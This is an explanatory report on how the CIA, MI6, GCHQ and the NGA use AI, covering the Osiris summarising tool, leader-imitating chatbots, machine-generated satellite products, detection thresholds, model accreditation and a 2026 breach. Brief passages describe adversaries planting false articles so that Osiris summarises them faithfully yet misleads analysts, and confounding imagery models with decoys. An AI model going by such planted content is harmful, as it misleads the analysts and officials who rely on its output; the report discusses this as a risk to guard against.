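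Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, identified the company as Rhombus Power and reported that in 2019 it had used generative AI to give US agencies summaries of the evidence for possible criminal cases. If so, a machine was writing text for them about seven years before the CIA's announcement. The claim is hard to assess because the article does not describe the model, and people in 2024 used the term "generative AI" loosely. Dudley mentions "charge sheets" that set out the data linking a suspect to a crime, and a program could fill in much of such a document from a template. He also says analysts validated the software's output, so the summaries are poor evidence that agencies were receiving unchecked machine-written reports.

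In 2021 Dudley called the implications of applied AI "not evolutionary, but revolutionary". But in *The Prevailing Narratives About Open-Source Intelligence Are Misguided*, Dudley and Clopper (2023) described the experiment as "largely a punitive journey" that had exposed a fundamental conflict over how the agencies understood open sources. They wrote this under the heading "The OSINT False Start", where OSINT stands for open-source intelligence.

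### The 137 projects of 2017

In September 2017, Dawn Meyerriecks, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, told a conference that the agency had 137 AI pilot projects, Defense Daily reported. Some automatically tagged objects in video, a task the Pentagon's Project Maven took on for drone footage the same year. Others tried to predict events from correlations in large amounts of data.

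The CIA's more than 300 projects of 2025 are roughly double the 137 reported in 2017, but this doesn't show that its use of AI doubled, because the two figures may not count the same thing. Asia Times (2017) called the 137 "pilot projects" and "experiments", while Arab News' *Data-swamped US spy agencies put hopes on artificial intelligence* (2017) described them as "different AI projects", many of them with developers in Silicon Valley. Meyerriecks gave the number under way at one moment, but the later figure may cover everything the agency tried over a year. The number of projects can also fall as use grows. If one good translation program replaces twenty experimental ones, the agency probably translates far more even though it has nineteen fewer projects.

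Linda Weissgold, who retired in 2023 as the CIA's deputy director for analysis, told Bajak that during her tenure the agency used conventional AI for translation and to alert analysts outside working hours. What had happened was classified, so the alert could only be a message to come in and look.

Meyerriecks thought the harder problem was getting leaders to accept what the machines produced. The president's daily briefing has to link its conclusions to evidence, and according to ExecutiveGov, she said nobody could take leaders a recommendation based on "a process that no one understands". Policon would have met that standard fairly easily, since an analyst could point to the navy's salience and show how changing it changed the answer, whereas a language model has no comparable number.

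### What analysts expected to keep

In *This Piece Was Written by a Machine*, Borene (2020) assumed that machines would enter intelligence analysis. She wrote that the remaining question was "how and when and in what capacities". The CIA's journal republished her article in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, with an editor's note saying that large language models had moved "from promise to reality", as she had anticipated.

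Dudley, writing a year after Borene, specified these capacities. Analysts would define the problem for the software, decide which data deserved the most weight at the start, and check the results before customers saw them. He took the rest of his answer from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who ranks reasoning about causes on a ladder. The lowest rung is association, such as noticing that websites with the same code sell the same drug. The next is intervention, which means predicting what will happen if the police shut down one of those sites. The highest is imagining what would have happened if the facts had been different, such as if the network's leading supplier had never entered the trade.

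Sable Spear used AI to find patterns in data, which is the lowest of the three levels in Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Dudley wanted more experiments with AI on the second level, where software might test the effect of removing someone from a network before the police tried it. He left the third level to people, relying on Pearl's view that computers could not reason about a world in which known facts were false.

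## The CIA's own language-model tools from 2023

In 2021 Dudley left it to people to imagine how events might have gone differently. By 2024 CIA analysts could use a chatbot to "explore alternative scenarios", according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) by Jennifer Ewbank, who headed the agency's digital directorate until early that year. The chatbot is part of Osiris, a tool built on large language models that summarises public information for analysts across the US intelligence agencies. CIA officials have said more about Osiris than about any other language-model tool the agency used before April 2026.

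### What Osiris does

Randy Nixon announced the tool in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT appeared. He directed the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which handles intelligence from public and commercial sources. Martin and Manson (2023), in *CIA Builds Own ChaptGPT Style AI Tool in Rivalry With China*, quote him as saying that the agency now collected so much that the volume could be "daunting and at times unusable". The new software would group related items, summarise them and send the right ones to analysts. Users would see the original source of what they read, and could ask questions and get answers that were "also sourced". All 18 US intelligence agencies would have access, but policymakers and the public would not. The CIA did not disclose the underlying model, or how it would stop information from leaking onto the open internet.

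Martin and Manson do not use the name Osiris, but later accounts of Osiris describe the same division, users and functions.

Bajak reported that thousands of analysts were using it by May 2024, though that could include people who had tried it only once. It ran on several companies' models. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, would not name them. He said the agency was trying all the major ones because they kept overtaking one another.

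Osiris uses only open-source material, which means anything public or for sale. Martin and Manson note that the agencies count purchased records of people's locations as open-source. None of the accounts of Osiris lists what its collection contains.

The language model comes last in a chain of programs. Ewbank says it summarises material which is itself "the result of AI-powered workflows", and the tasks she mentions include sorting, transcription and translation. If the translation software mistranslates a headline, the language model may repeat the mistake even while citing the right source.

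### One query, from news items to an analyst's paragraph

The closed port example shows how analysts and software divide the work. Its details are invented, but the steps follow what Nixon, Mulchandani and Ewbank described.

Over two weeks, 600 foreign articles, broadcasts and social media posts mention the port. Software has already transcribed and translated them and grouped them by subject. The analyst has read the clerk's secret message about the navy and the army trucks, so she types a question asking why the port has closed and whether anyone has seen army trucks there.

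Osiris returns three sentences, each with a link to its source item. The port authority has closed the port for ten days of dredging. Shipping companies expect delays of up to three weeks. Residents have reported army trucks near the gate at night.

She opens the links. The first is the newspaper's copy of the announcement, which supports the sentence. The second is one company's warning about one route, which the model presented as a general expectation. The third is a post about trucks that does not mention the army. The word "army" came from her question. She could easily have missed this mistake, because it agrees with what the clerk had told his case officer.

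She then uses the chatbot to question an assumption, as Ewbank suggested, by asking what she should expect to find if the dredging were genuine. The chatbot lists a tender, a contractor and a dredger on its way. Another search finds last autumn's tender, and she begins to take the official explanation more seriously.

The clerk's message is secret and Osiris handles only unclassified material, so she has to write her paragraph on a classified computer. She writes that the government has probably closed the port to move military cargo, that the port authority did advertise for a dredging contractor last autumn, and that her confidence is low because only one source mentions the navy. An analyst who relied on Osiris alone would probably have accepted the dredging story, because its collection didn't include the only evidence about the navy.

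| Stage | Who did the work |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The analyst and her manager |
| Selecting sources | Osiris, from a collection that specialists had shaped |
| Extracting information | Osiris, with the analyst checking the links |
| Forming the judgement | The analyst |
| Drafting the text | Osiris for the summary, the analyst for the paragraph |
| Reviewing and releasing | Her colleagues and supervisors |

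Some of these divisions depend on habit. An analyst in a hurry could copy the summary, including the army trucks, into her draft. If Osiris had put the port at the top of her morning reading, as Nixon hoped it would do with important items, the software would also have helped choose the question.

Ewbank stresses that Osiris "does not produce analytic products", but it does write prose that draws on many sources and cites them, as a finished report does. Its summaries differed from reports mainly in their audience, since they went to analysts, who were supposed to check them, rather than to policymakers. Software had therefore already written text for the CIA before the report Ellis announced in 2026, though that report may have been the first such text the agency was willing to call an intelligence report.

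### The "crazy, drunk friend"

Mulchandani said people should treat generative AI like a "crazy, drunk friend". He explained in an interview with Bajak (2024), *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*, that a drunk friend at a bar may say something wild that jolts you out of your usual way of thinking. He therefore thought the models were excellent for art and poetry and useful for brainstorming, but he would not yet use them for precise mathematics or to design an airplane. He also warned that they could be biased and focus too narrowly, which he called the "rabbit hole" problem.

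This is an odd defence of Osiris, because in the same interview Mulchandani named summarisation as the CIA's main use for language models, and a drunk friend is unlikely to summarise 600 news items reliably. He relied on analysts to catch the errors and said "our tradecraft has not changed". Analysts still had to be able to annotate and explain, "with full certainty", the data they cited and how they had reached their conclusions.

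Checking a summary against its linked sources works well for catching false statements but poorly for catching omissions. Mulchandani justified the tool by saying that no analyst could digest everything that came in each day. An analyst who cannot read all 600 items cannot tell whether the summary left out an important one.

Even providing the links was harder than Nixon had made it sound. In *Spies Supercharged*, a March 2024 episode of the CIA's podcast *The Langley Files*, Ewbank's successor, Juliane Gallina, said analysts had always had to show the source material behind their conclusions. She called tracing a model's newly written text back to its sources "a broad challenge". She was talking about language models in general and did not criticise Osiris, but she headed the directorate that ran it, and six months after the announcement she evidently did not consider the problem solved.

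Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, appeared on the same episode and began her list of risks with disinformation, meaning convincing fake articles, videos and recordings. She then named phishing emails and malicious software written with AI. These are mostly things that adversaries might do with their own models, but disinformation matters a great deal for a tool that processes whatever anyone publishes. If the navy planted five false articles about dredging, Osiris could summarise all five accurately, cite them correctly and still mislead the analyst. That same month, The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agencies' new open-source strategy called for new tradecraft and training to deal with false information from generative AI.

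Raman said that the CIA's internal governance of AI covered data security, ethics, law and technical guardrails, but she gave no example of anything it had stopped. When a host asked whether AI might one day help an analyst detect a terrorist threat that a human alone would miss, she answered that progress would come from "human-machine teaming". Gallina agreed and cited chess, saying that a person working with a program had beaten both people and programs playing alone. Chess is a weak comparison because both players see the whole board and the result is clear at the end. An analyst works with incomplete information and may wait years to learn whether her judgment was right, so neither she nor the agency can easily tell whether the software has made her better at her job.

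John Beieler, who led AI work at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), told Bajak that no developer could guarantee it had removed a particular piece of information from a trained model. This is a problem if the model was trained on private data about Americans. He also did not want agencies to deploy a model quickly and discover unexpected behaviour two or three years later. He was more cautious than Ratcliffe, who by 2026 was recommending "smart risks".

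Linda Weissgold, the CIA's former head of analysis, doubted that a president would ever accept "the black box just told me so" as an explanation. Links to sources only partly resolve her objection, because they let the analyst show the president where each fact in the summary came from, but not why the model picked those facts out of 600 items.

### Virtual leaders and secret networks

Weissgold also predicted that war-gaming would be generative AI's "killer app", and the CIA was already building something close to it. *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times article from January 2025 republished by The Star, reports that the agency had developed a chatbot over the previous two years that imitates foreign presidents and prime ministers. Analysts can question these virtual leaders. Previously they had relied on written profiles, which teams of analysts compile from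 spies' reports and public information to predict how a leader will behave. Nover quotes Mulchandani praising the chatbot as an app the agency had managed to deploy in a "cheaper, faster fashion". His remark is about software development and doesn't show that the virtual leaders behave like the real ones. Unlike Policon, the chatbot gives analysts no ratings to adjust, and a virtual president who announces that he will never reopen the port may be persuasive simply because he sounds right. The tool seems most useful for rehearsing an argument or thinking up questions. An analyst who quoted its answers as evidence of a leader's intentions would be letting the software form the judgement.

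Osiris could not use secret material, and William Burns, then the CIA's director, wanted models that could process both open and clandestine information. In May 2024 Microsoft announced a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks, although the government still had to accredit it for classified work. Mulchandani would not tell Bajak whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on such networks. By April 2025 the agency had put generative AI tools on its top-secret systems, according to The Washington Times (2025). Raman said at the time that she could imagine assistants helping analysts get through reports from thousands of sources. A year later, Ellis promised AI "co-workers" in every analytic platform. Since a model on a secret network could, in principle, read secret and public sources together, the CIA probably had the basic equipment for a machine-written report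 based on secret sources about a year before Ellis announced one, though nobody has said that his report used secret sources.

### The 2026 reorganisation and the November breach

When Gallina described her directorate in 2024, it included the open-source division as well as the agency's data scientists and software developers. In his June 2026 speech, Ratcliffe announced that it had become the Directorate of Mission Systems, without "offensive cyber or open-source duties". FedScoop reported that the new directorate focuses on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. The people who decide what Osiris reads and the engineers who run the agency's data systems now presumably answer to different managers. Thousands of users in other agencies would hardly notice this separation by itself, but any large change to the tool would need both groups.

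Five months later, on 24 November, The New York Times reported that hackers had broken into a broadly similar "open-source intelligence analysis system" and exposed unclassified information. The Straits Times republished the article as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). The breach affected the CIA, ODNI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. People familiar with the matter believed the hackers had used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had released earlier in the year to help organisations defend their networks. Investigators did not know who was responsible, though some early signs, including the use of Artex, pointed to China. The use of Artex is weak evidence, because the tool has been publicly available since July and criminals have used it against businesses around the world.

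*Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) cites a source who confirmed the breach and said that the exposure was limited and no classified networks were involved.

Neither article names the system or mentions Osiris, and no other source links the two. The description would fit Osiris, which analysts at many agencies use to study public material, but it would also fit commercial products. The company Primer, for example, offers AI search of public sources in 100 languages, and its documents list two unnamed intelligence agencies among its customers.

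Whichever system it was, the analysts' questions may be more useful to a spy than the documents. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that anyone who could see what analysts were searching for would learn US intelligence priorities and blind spots "without ever touching a classified file". He added that such systems are hard to secure because they must stay connected to the public internet. In the port example, the analyst's question about army trucks leaves the classified network, although the clerk's message does not. If the port's government read that question, it would know the Americans doubted the dredging story, and it might start asking which of its employees had seen the trucks.

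## What the CIA and MI6 said in 2024, and MI6 since

A year after Nixon announced Osiris, CIA director William Burns and MI6 chief Richard Moore said in the Financial Times that both agencies were using generative AI. Their joint article, *Intelligence Partnership helps the US and UK stay ahead* (Burns and Moore, 2024), appeared on 7 September 2024, and the CIA posted the full text two days later. The article is mostly about Russia, China and the Middle East, and only two sentences discuss AI.

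They said they were using AI for work "from summarisation to ideation to helping identify key information in a sea of data". They also said they were training AI to help protect and "red team" their own operations, so that these could stay secret. A red team plays the enemy to find weaknesses.

The article contained little new about the CIA, because Osiris already covered all three uses in the first sentence. It contained more about MI6, because Moore had mentioned AI in a speech the year before without saying what kind. But the two men wrote "we" throughout, so the first sentence would be accurate even if MI6 had used generative AI for only one of the three purposes.

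### The four uses in the port example

Burns and Moore gave no examples, so the following examples are invented. They are again about the closed port, and in them the clerk in the harbour master's office is a source for MI6.

Suppose the clerk has sent 140 messages in six years. His case officer moves to another post, and a language model condenses the messages into two pages for her successor. This is summarisation, which belongs to the stage of extracting information. The new officer learns within minutes that the clerk is reliable on ship movements. But if the model leaves out that he once passed on a rumour about a naval visit that never took place, she will trust his account of the army trucks more than she should.

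Ideation means generating ideas. The officer asks the model why a navy might close a commercial port and gets several possible explanations, including a weapons shipment, a stray mine, an exercise, and an admiral with money in a rival port. She then asks who besides the clerk might know, and the answers include tug pilots and crane mechanics. The explanations help her form the judgement, and the list of trades helps her choose sources. A bad idea does little harm if she discards it, so this use suits a tool whose output is sometimes made up. The main danger is that she stops thinking once she has a list.

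Finding key information is also part of selecting sources. Suppose MI6 holds two million customs and haulage records, of which 20 concern the trucks. A program that catches 95% of the relevant records and wrongly flags 1% of the others will find 19 of the 20, along with about 20,000 false leads. The officer would have to open roughly a thousand records for each useful one. If the program wrongly flagged only 0.001%, she would have about 20 false leads and could check all the flagged records in a morning. An agency could truthfully say that either program helps to identify key information.

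For the red team, MI6 might gather the phone locations, hotel bookings and camera footage that the port's security service could obtain, and train a program to pick out the intelligence officer among several thousand foreign visitors. If the program finds her because her phone goes dead every second Tuesday, she changes her habits. This work falls outside the six stages because it protects a report's source rather than producing a report. Burns and Moore wrote only about protecting operations, but a similar program could also help at the review stage by checking whether a draft could identify the clerk, perhaps through a detail from a schedule that only three people see.

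### What Burns and Moore did not claim

They did not mention a report written by a machine. They named no system and gave no measure of results, such as how often a summary was wrong or how much time the tools saved. They also didn't say who checked the output, beyond a general tribute to "outstanding people". But a list that runs "from" one thing "to" another usually gives only examples, so by leaving out drafting they did not deny that anybody was using AI for it.

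Some press coverage exaggerated the claims. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that the agencies had "developed AI models" to test their operations. Burns and Moore wrote of "training AI", which could mean adjusting a company's existing model with the agency's own records. In 2026, press coverage exaggerated Ellis's remark about the CIA report in a similar way.

### Who writes Britain's assessments

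MI6 is only partly comparable to the CIA, because the CIA both runs agents and writes all-source assessments, while Britain separates the two jobs. MI6's main job is recruiting and running agents abroad, which Moore has described as something nobody else in the British government can do. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, part of the Cabinet Office, writes the all-source assessments. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, does similar work for defence ministers and the armed forces.

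If Britain were investigating the port closure, MI6 would report what the clerk said about the navy and how far it trusted him. An analyst at the Joint Intelligence Organisation would compare that report with the satellite image and the newspaper's dredging announcement, and might decide that the clerk was wrong. She, rather than MI6, would write a conclusion such as "the government has probably closed the port to move military cargo". At the CIA, one directorate could handle the clerk as a source and another could write that conclusion.

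How well the comparison works therefore depends on whether the CIA's machine-generated report was raw or finished intelligence, which the CIA has not disclosed. If the report came from the Directorate of Operations, as the post on Legal Tech Monitor suggests, MI6 is the right agency to compare. If it was a finished assessment, the better comparison is with the Joint Intelligence Organisation or Defence Intelligence, and an MI6 chief does not speak for either. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned the Alan Turing Institute's study of AI and uncertainty.

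Summarisation is also a more revealing admission from MI6 than it would be from an agency of analysts, because of this division of labour. A raw report is already largely a summary of what an agent said. If the case officer types nine pages of notes after dinner with the clerk, a model reduces them to one page, and a colleague in London approves it for release, the model has produced the content of a raw intelligence report. MI6 could have been issuing such pages in 2024 and truthfully calling the practice summarisation, though nothing in the joint article shows that it was. Whether the CIA's 2026 report was a "first" therefore depends partly on what each agency calls a report.

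### MI6's chiefs on AI, 2018 to 2026

MI6's chiefs seldom speak in public, and when they do, they want to attract recruits, public trust and the help of technology companies as well as to inform people. They therefore have little reason to describe a tool that failed. *'More Open to Stay Secret'* (2021), a commentary from RUSI, a London defence research institute, noted after Moore's first public speech that British agencies were making more effort to promote their work.

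Their interest in the technology predates chatbots. In a 2018 speech published by MI6, Moore's predecessor, Alex Younger, called bulk data and machine learning "a golden opportunity", though he also thought the data age might threaten traditional spying methods. Moore emphasised the threat in a speech on 30 November 2021. DW's *UK spy chief* (2021) quotes him on adversaries "pouring money and ambition into mastering artificial intelligence". BBC's *MI6 must adapt to new technology to survive, says spy chief* explains that facial recognition and biometric data make it far harder for an officer to enter a hostile country under a false identity. Moore's remedy was to work with outside companies, because "unlike Q in the Bond movies, we cannot do it all in-house".

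By July 2023, Moore was describing how his own officers used AI. In *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head of SIS, 19 July 2023* (Moore, 2023), he told an audience in Prague that his teams used AI to "augment – but not replace" their own judgement when they tried to predict people's behaviour. He said they also used AI and bulk data to trace and interrupt arms shipments to Russia. This resembles Sable Spear's search for traffickers, but Moore gave no figures.

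Moore's remark about judgement is bolder than anything in the joint article. Ellis promised in 2026 that AI would not do the thinking for the CIA's analysts, whereas Moore said three years earlier that it was already contributing to his officers' thinking. Suppose the officer expects the clerk to refuse to photograph the trucks, but the program predicts that he will agree. The program is augmenting her judgement if she sometimes overrules it, but has replaced her judgement if she follows it every time, whatever the official description. Moore did not say how often his officers and their software disagreed, or who turned out to be right.

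Moore acknowledged that the balance could shift, and said digital tools might come to predict human behaviour better than people can. He still saw a need for human spies, arguing that as AI made public information easier to search, the secrets beyond its reach would become more valuable. Agents can also raise questions that the service did not know to ask. For example, the clerk might mention, unprompted, that the navy has also closed the fishing harbour next door. A model working from existing files could not supply that fact, however well it reasoned.

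Moore's reasons for expecting human intelligence to survive are good reasons to keep agents, but they don't show that people should write the reports. Once an agent has told an officer about the fishing harbour, a machine can write it up. Moore's argument is compatible with software doing nearly all the work after that meeting.

Blaise Metreweli succeeded Moore in the autumn of 2025. She had been MI6's "Q", responsible for its technology, and had studied AI, anthropology and psychology. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025* (Metreweli, 2025), she said MI6 would excel at AI, using it "to augment, not replace, our human skills". She wanted officers to be as fluent in Python, a programming language, as in foreign languages. Her wording is almost the same as Moore's, except that she referred to "human skills" and he referred to judgement. A later RUSI commentary also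 found that she echoed her predecessors on technology and human intelligence. "Skills" is broader than judgement and includes writing, but she gave no examples to show whether she intended the broader meaning.

Near the end of the speech she said that "only people can decide which path to follow". CIA director Ratcliffe used the same words in his June 2026 speech and may have taken them from her. Neither speaker accompanied them with a rule about who must approve an AI-written draft.

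Moore, who had by then retired from MI6, spoke at the April 2026 summit where Ellis announced the CIA report. SCSP's summary calls him "MI6 Chief", so readers could mistake his remarks for current British policy. He said that AI greatly shortens the time between picking up information on the battlefield and acting on it. This also leaves less time to check the information, and on the battlefield a mistaken report may lead to an attack within minutes.

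Metreweli spoke again on 5 December 2026, at the Doha Forum in Qatar. These were only her second public remarks as chief, according to *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril, says conflict with Russia* (Holden, 2026). She treated AI largely as a danger, warning that technology "makes deception cheap" and speaking of the risks of increasingly autonomous tools, according to the official transcript, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026* (Metreweli, 2026). Easier deception is a problem for MI6 too, since someone who wants to mislead it can now forge a convincing document in a few minutes.

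Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) reports that Metreweli described MI6 as an early adopter of AI and said "we're with the labs". Ellis had spoken of AI companies more warily in April, as suppliers whose whims could limit the CIA. Metreweli also urged developers to keep humans involved in all key decisions. Ellis said human beings would be "making" them, which is a larger role than being involved. The difference may be accidental, because Metreweli's wording is a paraphrase and she was addressing companies, not her own officers.

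She referred to "imminent recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI systems will soon begin to build better AI systems. If she is right, the tools meant to "augment, not replace" officers will soon change. An officer who can catch a model's mistakes this year may be unable to follow its reasoning in two years, and MI6 would then need another way to check its work.

### GCHQ, MI5 and an outside inquiry

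GCHQ made the broadest claim about British use. Its head told a London conference in 2025 that all the country's spies had access to AI tools at their workstations, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. That would be true even if the tools only translated text. But if they included a language model, officers who write raw reports could have used it to draft them at least several months before Ellis spoke.

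MI5, the domestic security service, has concentrated on how other people use AI. Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, reports that MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre in October and said terrorists were already exploiting the technology. Because the centre deals with the threat from AI, its creation is not evidence that MI5 uses AI to write assessments.

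The campaign group Privacy International tried to establish from outside how the agencies use these tools. Its *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) concludes that they use them almost entirely in secret. A longer report published alongside it lists the likely uses as summarisation, translation, sentiment analysis, profiling and identifying key information in a "sea of data". The report puts that last phrase in quotation marks, and Burns and Moore used the same phrase in 2024, so part of the list probably comes from their article and cannot independently confirm it.

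The group also found that intelligence agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. A hospital that used AI to profile its patients would normally have to be able to justify this to a regulator, but an exempt agency may never have to give a similar justification for using software to summarise an agent's words or flag a person's name.

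## Satellite intelligence released with "no human hands" in 2025

In June 2025, ten months before Ellis's speech, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth said that some of the intelligence his agency was sending to readers had "not been touched by human hands" and was "100 percent machine-generated", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. Whitworth was then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces geospatial intelligence, or GEOINT, from satellite images and other location data. He was speaking at a technology expo in Washington hosted by SCSP, which also hosted the summit where Ellis spoke. No quoted official has said that the CIA's report went out without a person having handled it.

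### From image to product

NGA has not published its exact procedure, but Whitworth has publicly described most of it. The work begins with computer vision, software that finds and names objects in pictures. Analysts train the software through data labelling, marking objects in old images so that a model can learn from them.

In *Transforming Terrain*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, Whitworth compared this with the cameras that recognise travellers at airports. A traveller's face fills about 80% of the camera's view. NGA looks for objects that people are often trying to hide and that fill about 0.00002% of the picture, a figure he deliberately made imprecise. In an image of a billion pixels, such an object would cover 200 pixels, or a square about 14 pixels wide.

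When Tuesday's satellite image of the closed port arrives, software runs the trained model over it, a step called inference. For each possible object, the model produces a location, a category such as "cargo ship" and a score for how well the object fits that category. The software drops any object that scores below a chosen threshold and counts the rest. It then fills in a template with the time, the coordinates and a line such as "eleven vessels at anchor, berths empty", and sends the page to subscribers.

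None of this requires a language model. A report produced by filling a number and a place into a template cannot contain an invented strike at the docks, as a chatbot's might. The report can still be wrong, because the image-recognition model may miss a ship or mistake a barge for one.

The basic technique isn't recent either. In August 2024 Whitworth told reporters that his agency had used computer vision for decades, and that it "sometimes renders automatic findings and text", according to a Defense Writers Group transcript (2024). He said newer models could do this "while we might be asleep". By June 2026 even images that a person was going to study went through the software first, according to MeriTalk, which cites Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations.

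### Setting the detection threshold

The score at which the software accepts an object is its detection threshold, and somebody has to choose it. Suppose NGA wants to know where a country's naval patrol boats are. In one day the model examines 10,000 boat-sized objects along the coast, of which 100 really are patrol boats. With invented figures, three possible thresholds might give these results:

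| Threshold | Patrol boats found | Patrol boats missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 | 5 | 400 | 19% |
| 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 96% |

Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also discards real boats, usually the ones that are half-hidden or badly lit. At 0.95, a reader can trust nearly every alert, but the software misses half the patrol boats, so a page that reports none in a harbour is weak evidence that none are there.

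The right setting depends on what each mistake costs:

total cost = (cost of a miss × misses) + (cost of a false alarm × false alarms)

For an office that warns of attacks, a miss might be 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 50, the totals for the three thresholds are 650, 1,040 and 2,502, so the lowest threshold is best. For an office that picks targets, a false alarm could mean sinking a fishing boat. If that is 50 times as bad as a miss, the totals are 20,005, 2,020 and 150, so the highest threshold is best. A single product sent automatically to both offices will therefore suit at most one of them.

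The share of correct alerts also depends on the location. Along a quieter coast, with only ten patrol boats among the 10,000 objects, the same model at the 0.80 threshold would find eight of the boats and still raise about 40 false alarms, so only one alert in six would be correct.

A claim of high accuracy can hide all this. At 0.80 on the first coast, the software classifies 9,940 of the 10,000 objects correctly (99.4%), but a third of its alerts are wrong. A program that never reported a patrol boat would be 99% accurate.

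An analyst could set the threshold at 0.50 and check all 495 alerts herself. If she rejected every false one, she would report 95 boats and no false alarms, which is better than any threshold achieves alone. At a minute per alert, this would take just over eight hours. But in May 2025, in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) put his agency's total at "millions of detects" a day. At the same pace, checking each million would take more than 2,000 people a full working day. NGA therefore has to let most detections pass unchecked or ignore them, and it must decide which ones a person should see.

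Whitworth answered in June 2025 that software sometimes needs "AI humility", and that a human may need to double-check the result in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. This exception covers all three of the missions by which he had defined his agency two weeks earlier, when he told the GEOINT Symposium that "warning, targeting, and safety are what we do". Perhaps the agency releases routine counts unchecked and has a person check anything that could lead to a strike, but he did not say which results need checking.

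He had given another reason for human checks the previous August. He said clever adversaries would try to confound the models and their training data, and he trusted analysts with 10 to 40 years' experience to notice. If the navy in the port example moored a few dummy patrol boats, a veteran analyst might wonder why they never moved, but a page released automatically would reach its readers before she saw it.

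### The label and its matrix

NGA's machine-made products carry a standard border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT". Whitworth said the border includes a matrix that shows whether a machine distributed the product or worked out what the image shows, which the trade calls exploitation.

In the port example, the matrix would distinguish three kinds of page. In the first, the model counts the ships and an analyst checks and approves the page just before release. In the second, an analyst counts the ships, which is the only part that requires skill, and software sends her figure to subscribers. In the third, software does both, and only this page is "100 percent machine-generated" in any ordinary sense.

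Whitworth's best-known phrase is ambiguous. He said that no human hands take part "in that particular template and that particular dissemination", which could describe the second kind of page. Moments later he said that "what you are looking at" was wholly machine-generated, which describes the third. NGA was most likely sending out both kinds, but it has not released the numbers. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the agency could not release an image of the template or the full text of the disclosures.

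The spokesperson said that software also writes the label, using information included with the product. This is sensible at high volume, but the label's accuracy then depends on the accuracy of those records. If an analyst opens the port image and only glances at it, the system has to record either that a person interpreted the image or that nobody did, and neither is quite accurate.

Whitworth wanted military commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know how a product was made so that they could "assess and possibly ask additional questions". He also wanted them to understand the risk they were accepting. A reader who knows that no analyst has looked at the image can call an analyst before acting.

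The label is less helpful to a reader who has no time to call. As Whitworth described it, the matrix covers who did the work but not how often that work is wrong. A commander who receives an alert about a patrol boat would see the same words whether the software's alerts were right 19% of the time or 96%. The undisclosed text may include an error rate or a confidence level, which would make the label much more useful.

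### Project Maven and the accreditation of models

NGA's vision models come largely from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because it was collecting far more drone video and satellite imagery than its analysts could look at. The software was meant to scan the material first and help people decide what to examine. Maven was in operational use by early 2018. In January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency took over the part that deals with imagery, now called NGA Maven.

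The Pentagon's AI office runs a sister product, Maven Smart System, which puts many kinds of military data on one screen. Whitworth described NGA Maven as the engine and Maven Smart System as the interface. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) reported in September that the interface had spread widely and replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. An officer may therefore see a detection as a symbol on a map and never open a page with a border around it. In his published remarks, Whitworth does not say whether the "machine-generated" label also appears on the map.

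In August 2024, as more groups built their own models, NGA launched a trial scheme to tell good ones from bad ones, called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that a model would move through four levels. The first covers documentation, the training regimen and whether the people involved hold the right certificates. The second examines the data used to build the model. At the third, assessors compare the model's outputs with its inputs. Whitworth did not expect to reach the fourth for some time.

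A model could therefore hold a first- or second-level accreditation before anyone in the scheme had checked how many patrol boats it misses. The early levels still have some value, since an assessor can see from the data that a model was trained only on clear-weather images and will probably fail in haze. But "accredited" by itself describes how carefully people built a model. By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one of them in use in NGA Maven. Whitworth did not give their levels, and nobody has said whether either model produces the pages that no human touches before release.

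NGA opened the scheme to companies in 2026. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a 90-day process that could give successful firms an advantage in winning contracts. The campaign ran until 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, said the agency had neither the time nor the expertise to build the most advanced models itself. As NGA buys more models, it will depend more on this kind of inspection, because its own analysts will not have watched the models being trained.

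### Volume, speed and accuracy

In his May 2025 keynote, Whitworth said NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024. He said the delay in running its models had fallen by 80% in about a year. While discussing cabinet-level readers, he said the agency was issuing key publications at nearly eight times the rate of three years earlier.

None of these figures is a count of machine-generated products. The 20,000 users worked with Maven's detections in about 35 military tools and may never have received a labelled product. Whitworth attributed the rise in publications to events from the Middle East to the Korean Peninsula and to demand for his analysts' expertise, so the rise is poor evidence that software was writing for the cabinet. He clearly thought the president should know about the label, but no source gives the number of labelled products the White House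 received.

The larger gap is the lack of information about accuracy. NGA's explainer lists, among the ways Maven has helped military commands, improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It doesn't describe a test, give an error rate or identify the objects involved. A model may well be better than a tired analyst at counting airliners on a runway but much worse at telling a missile launcher from a fuel truck under netting.

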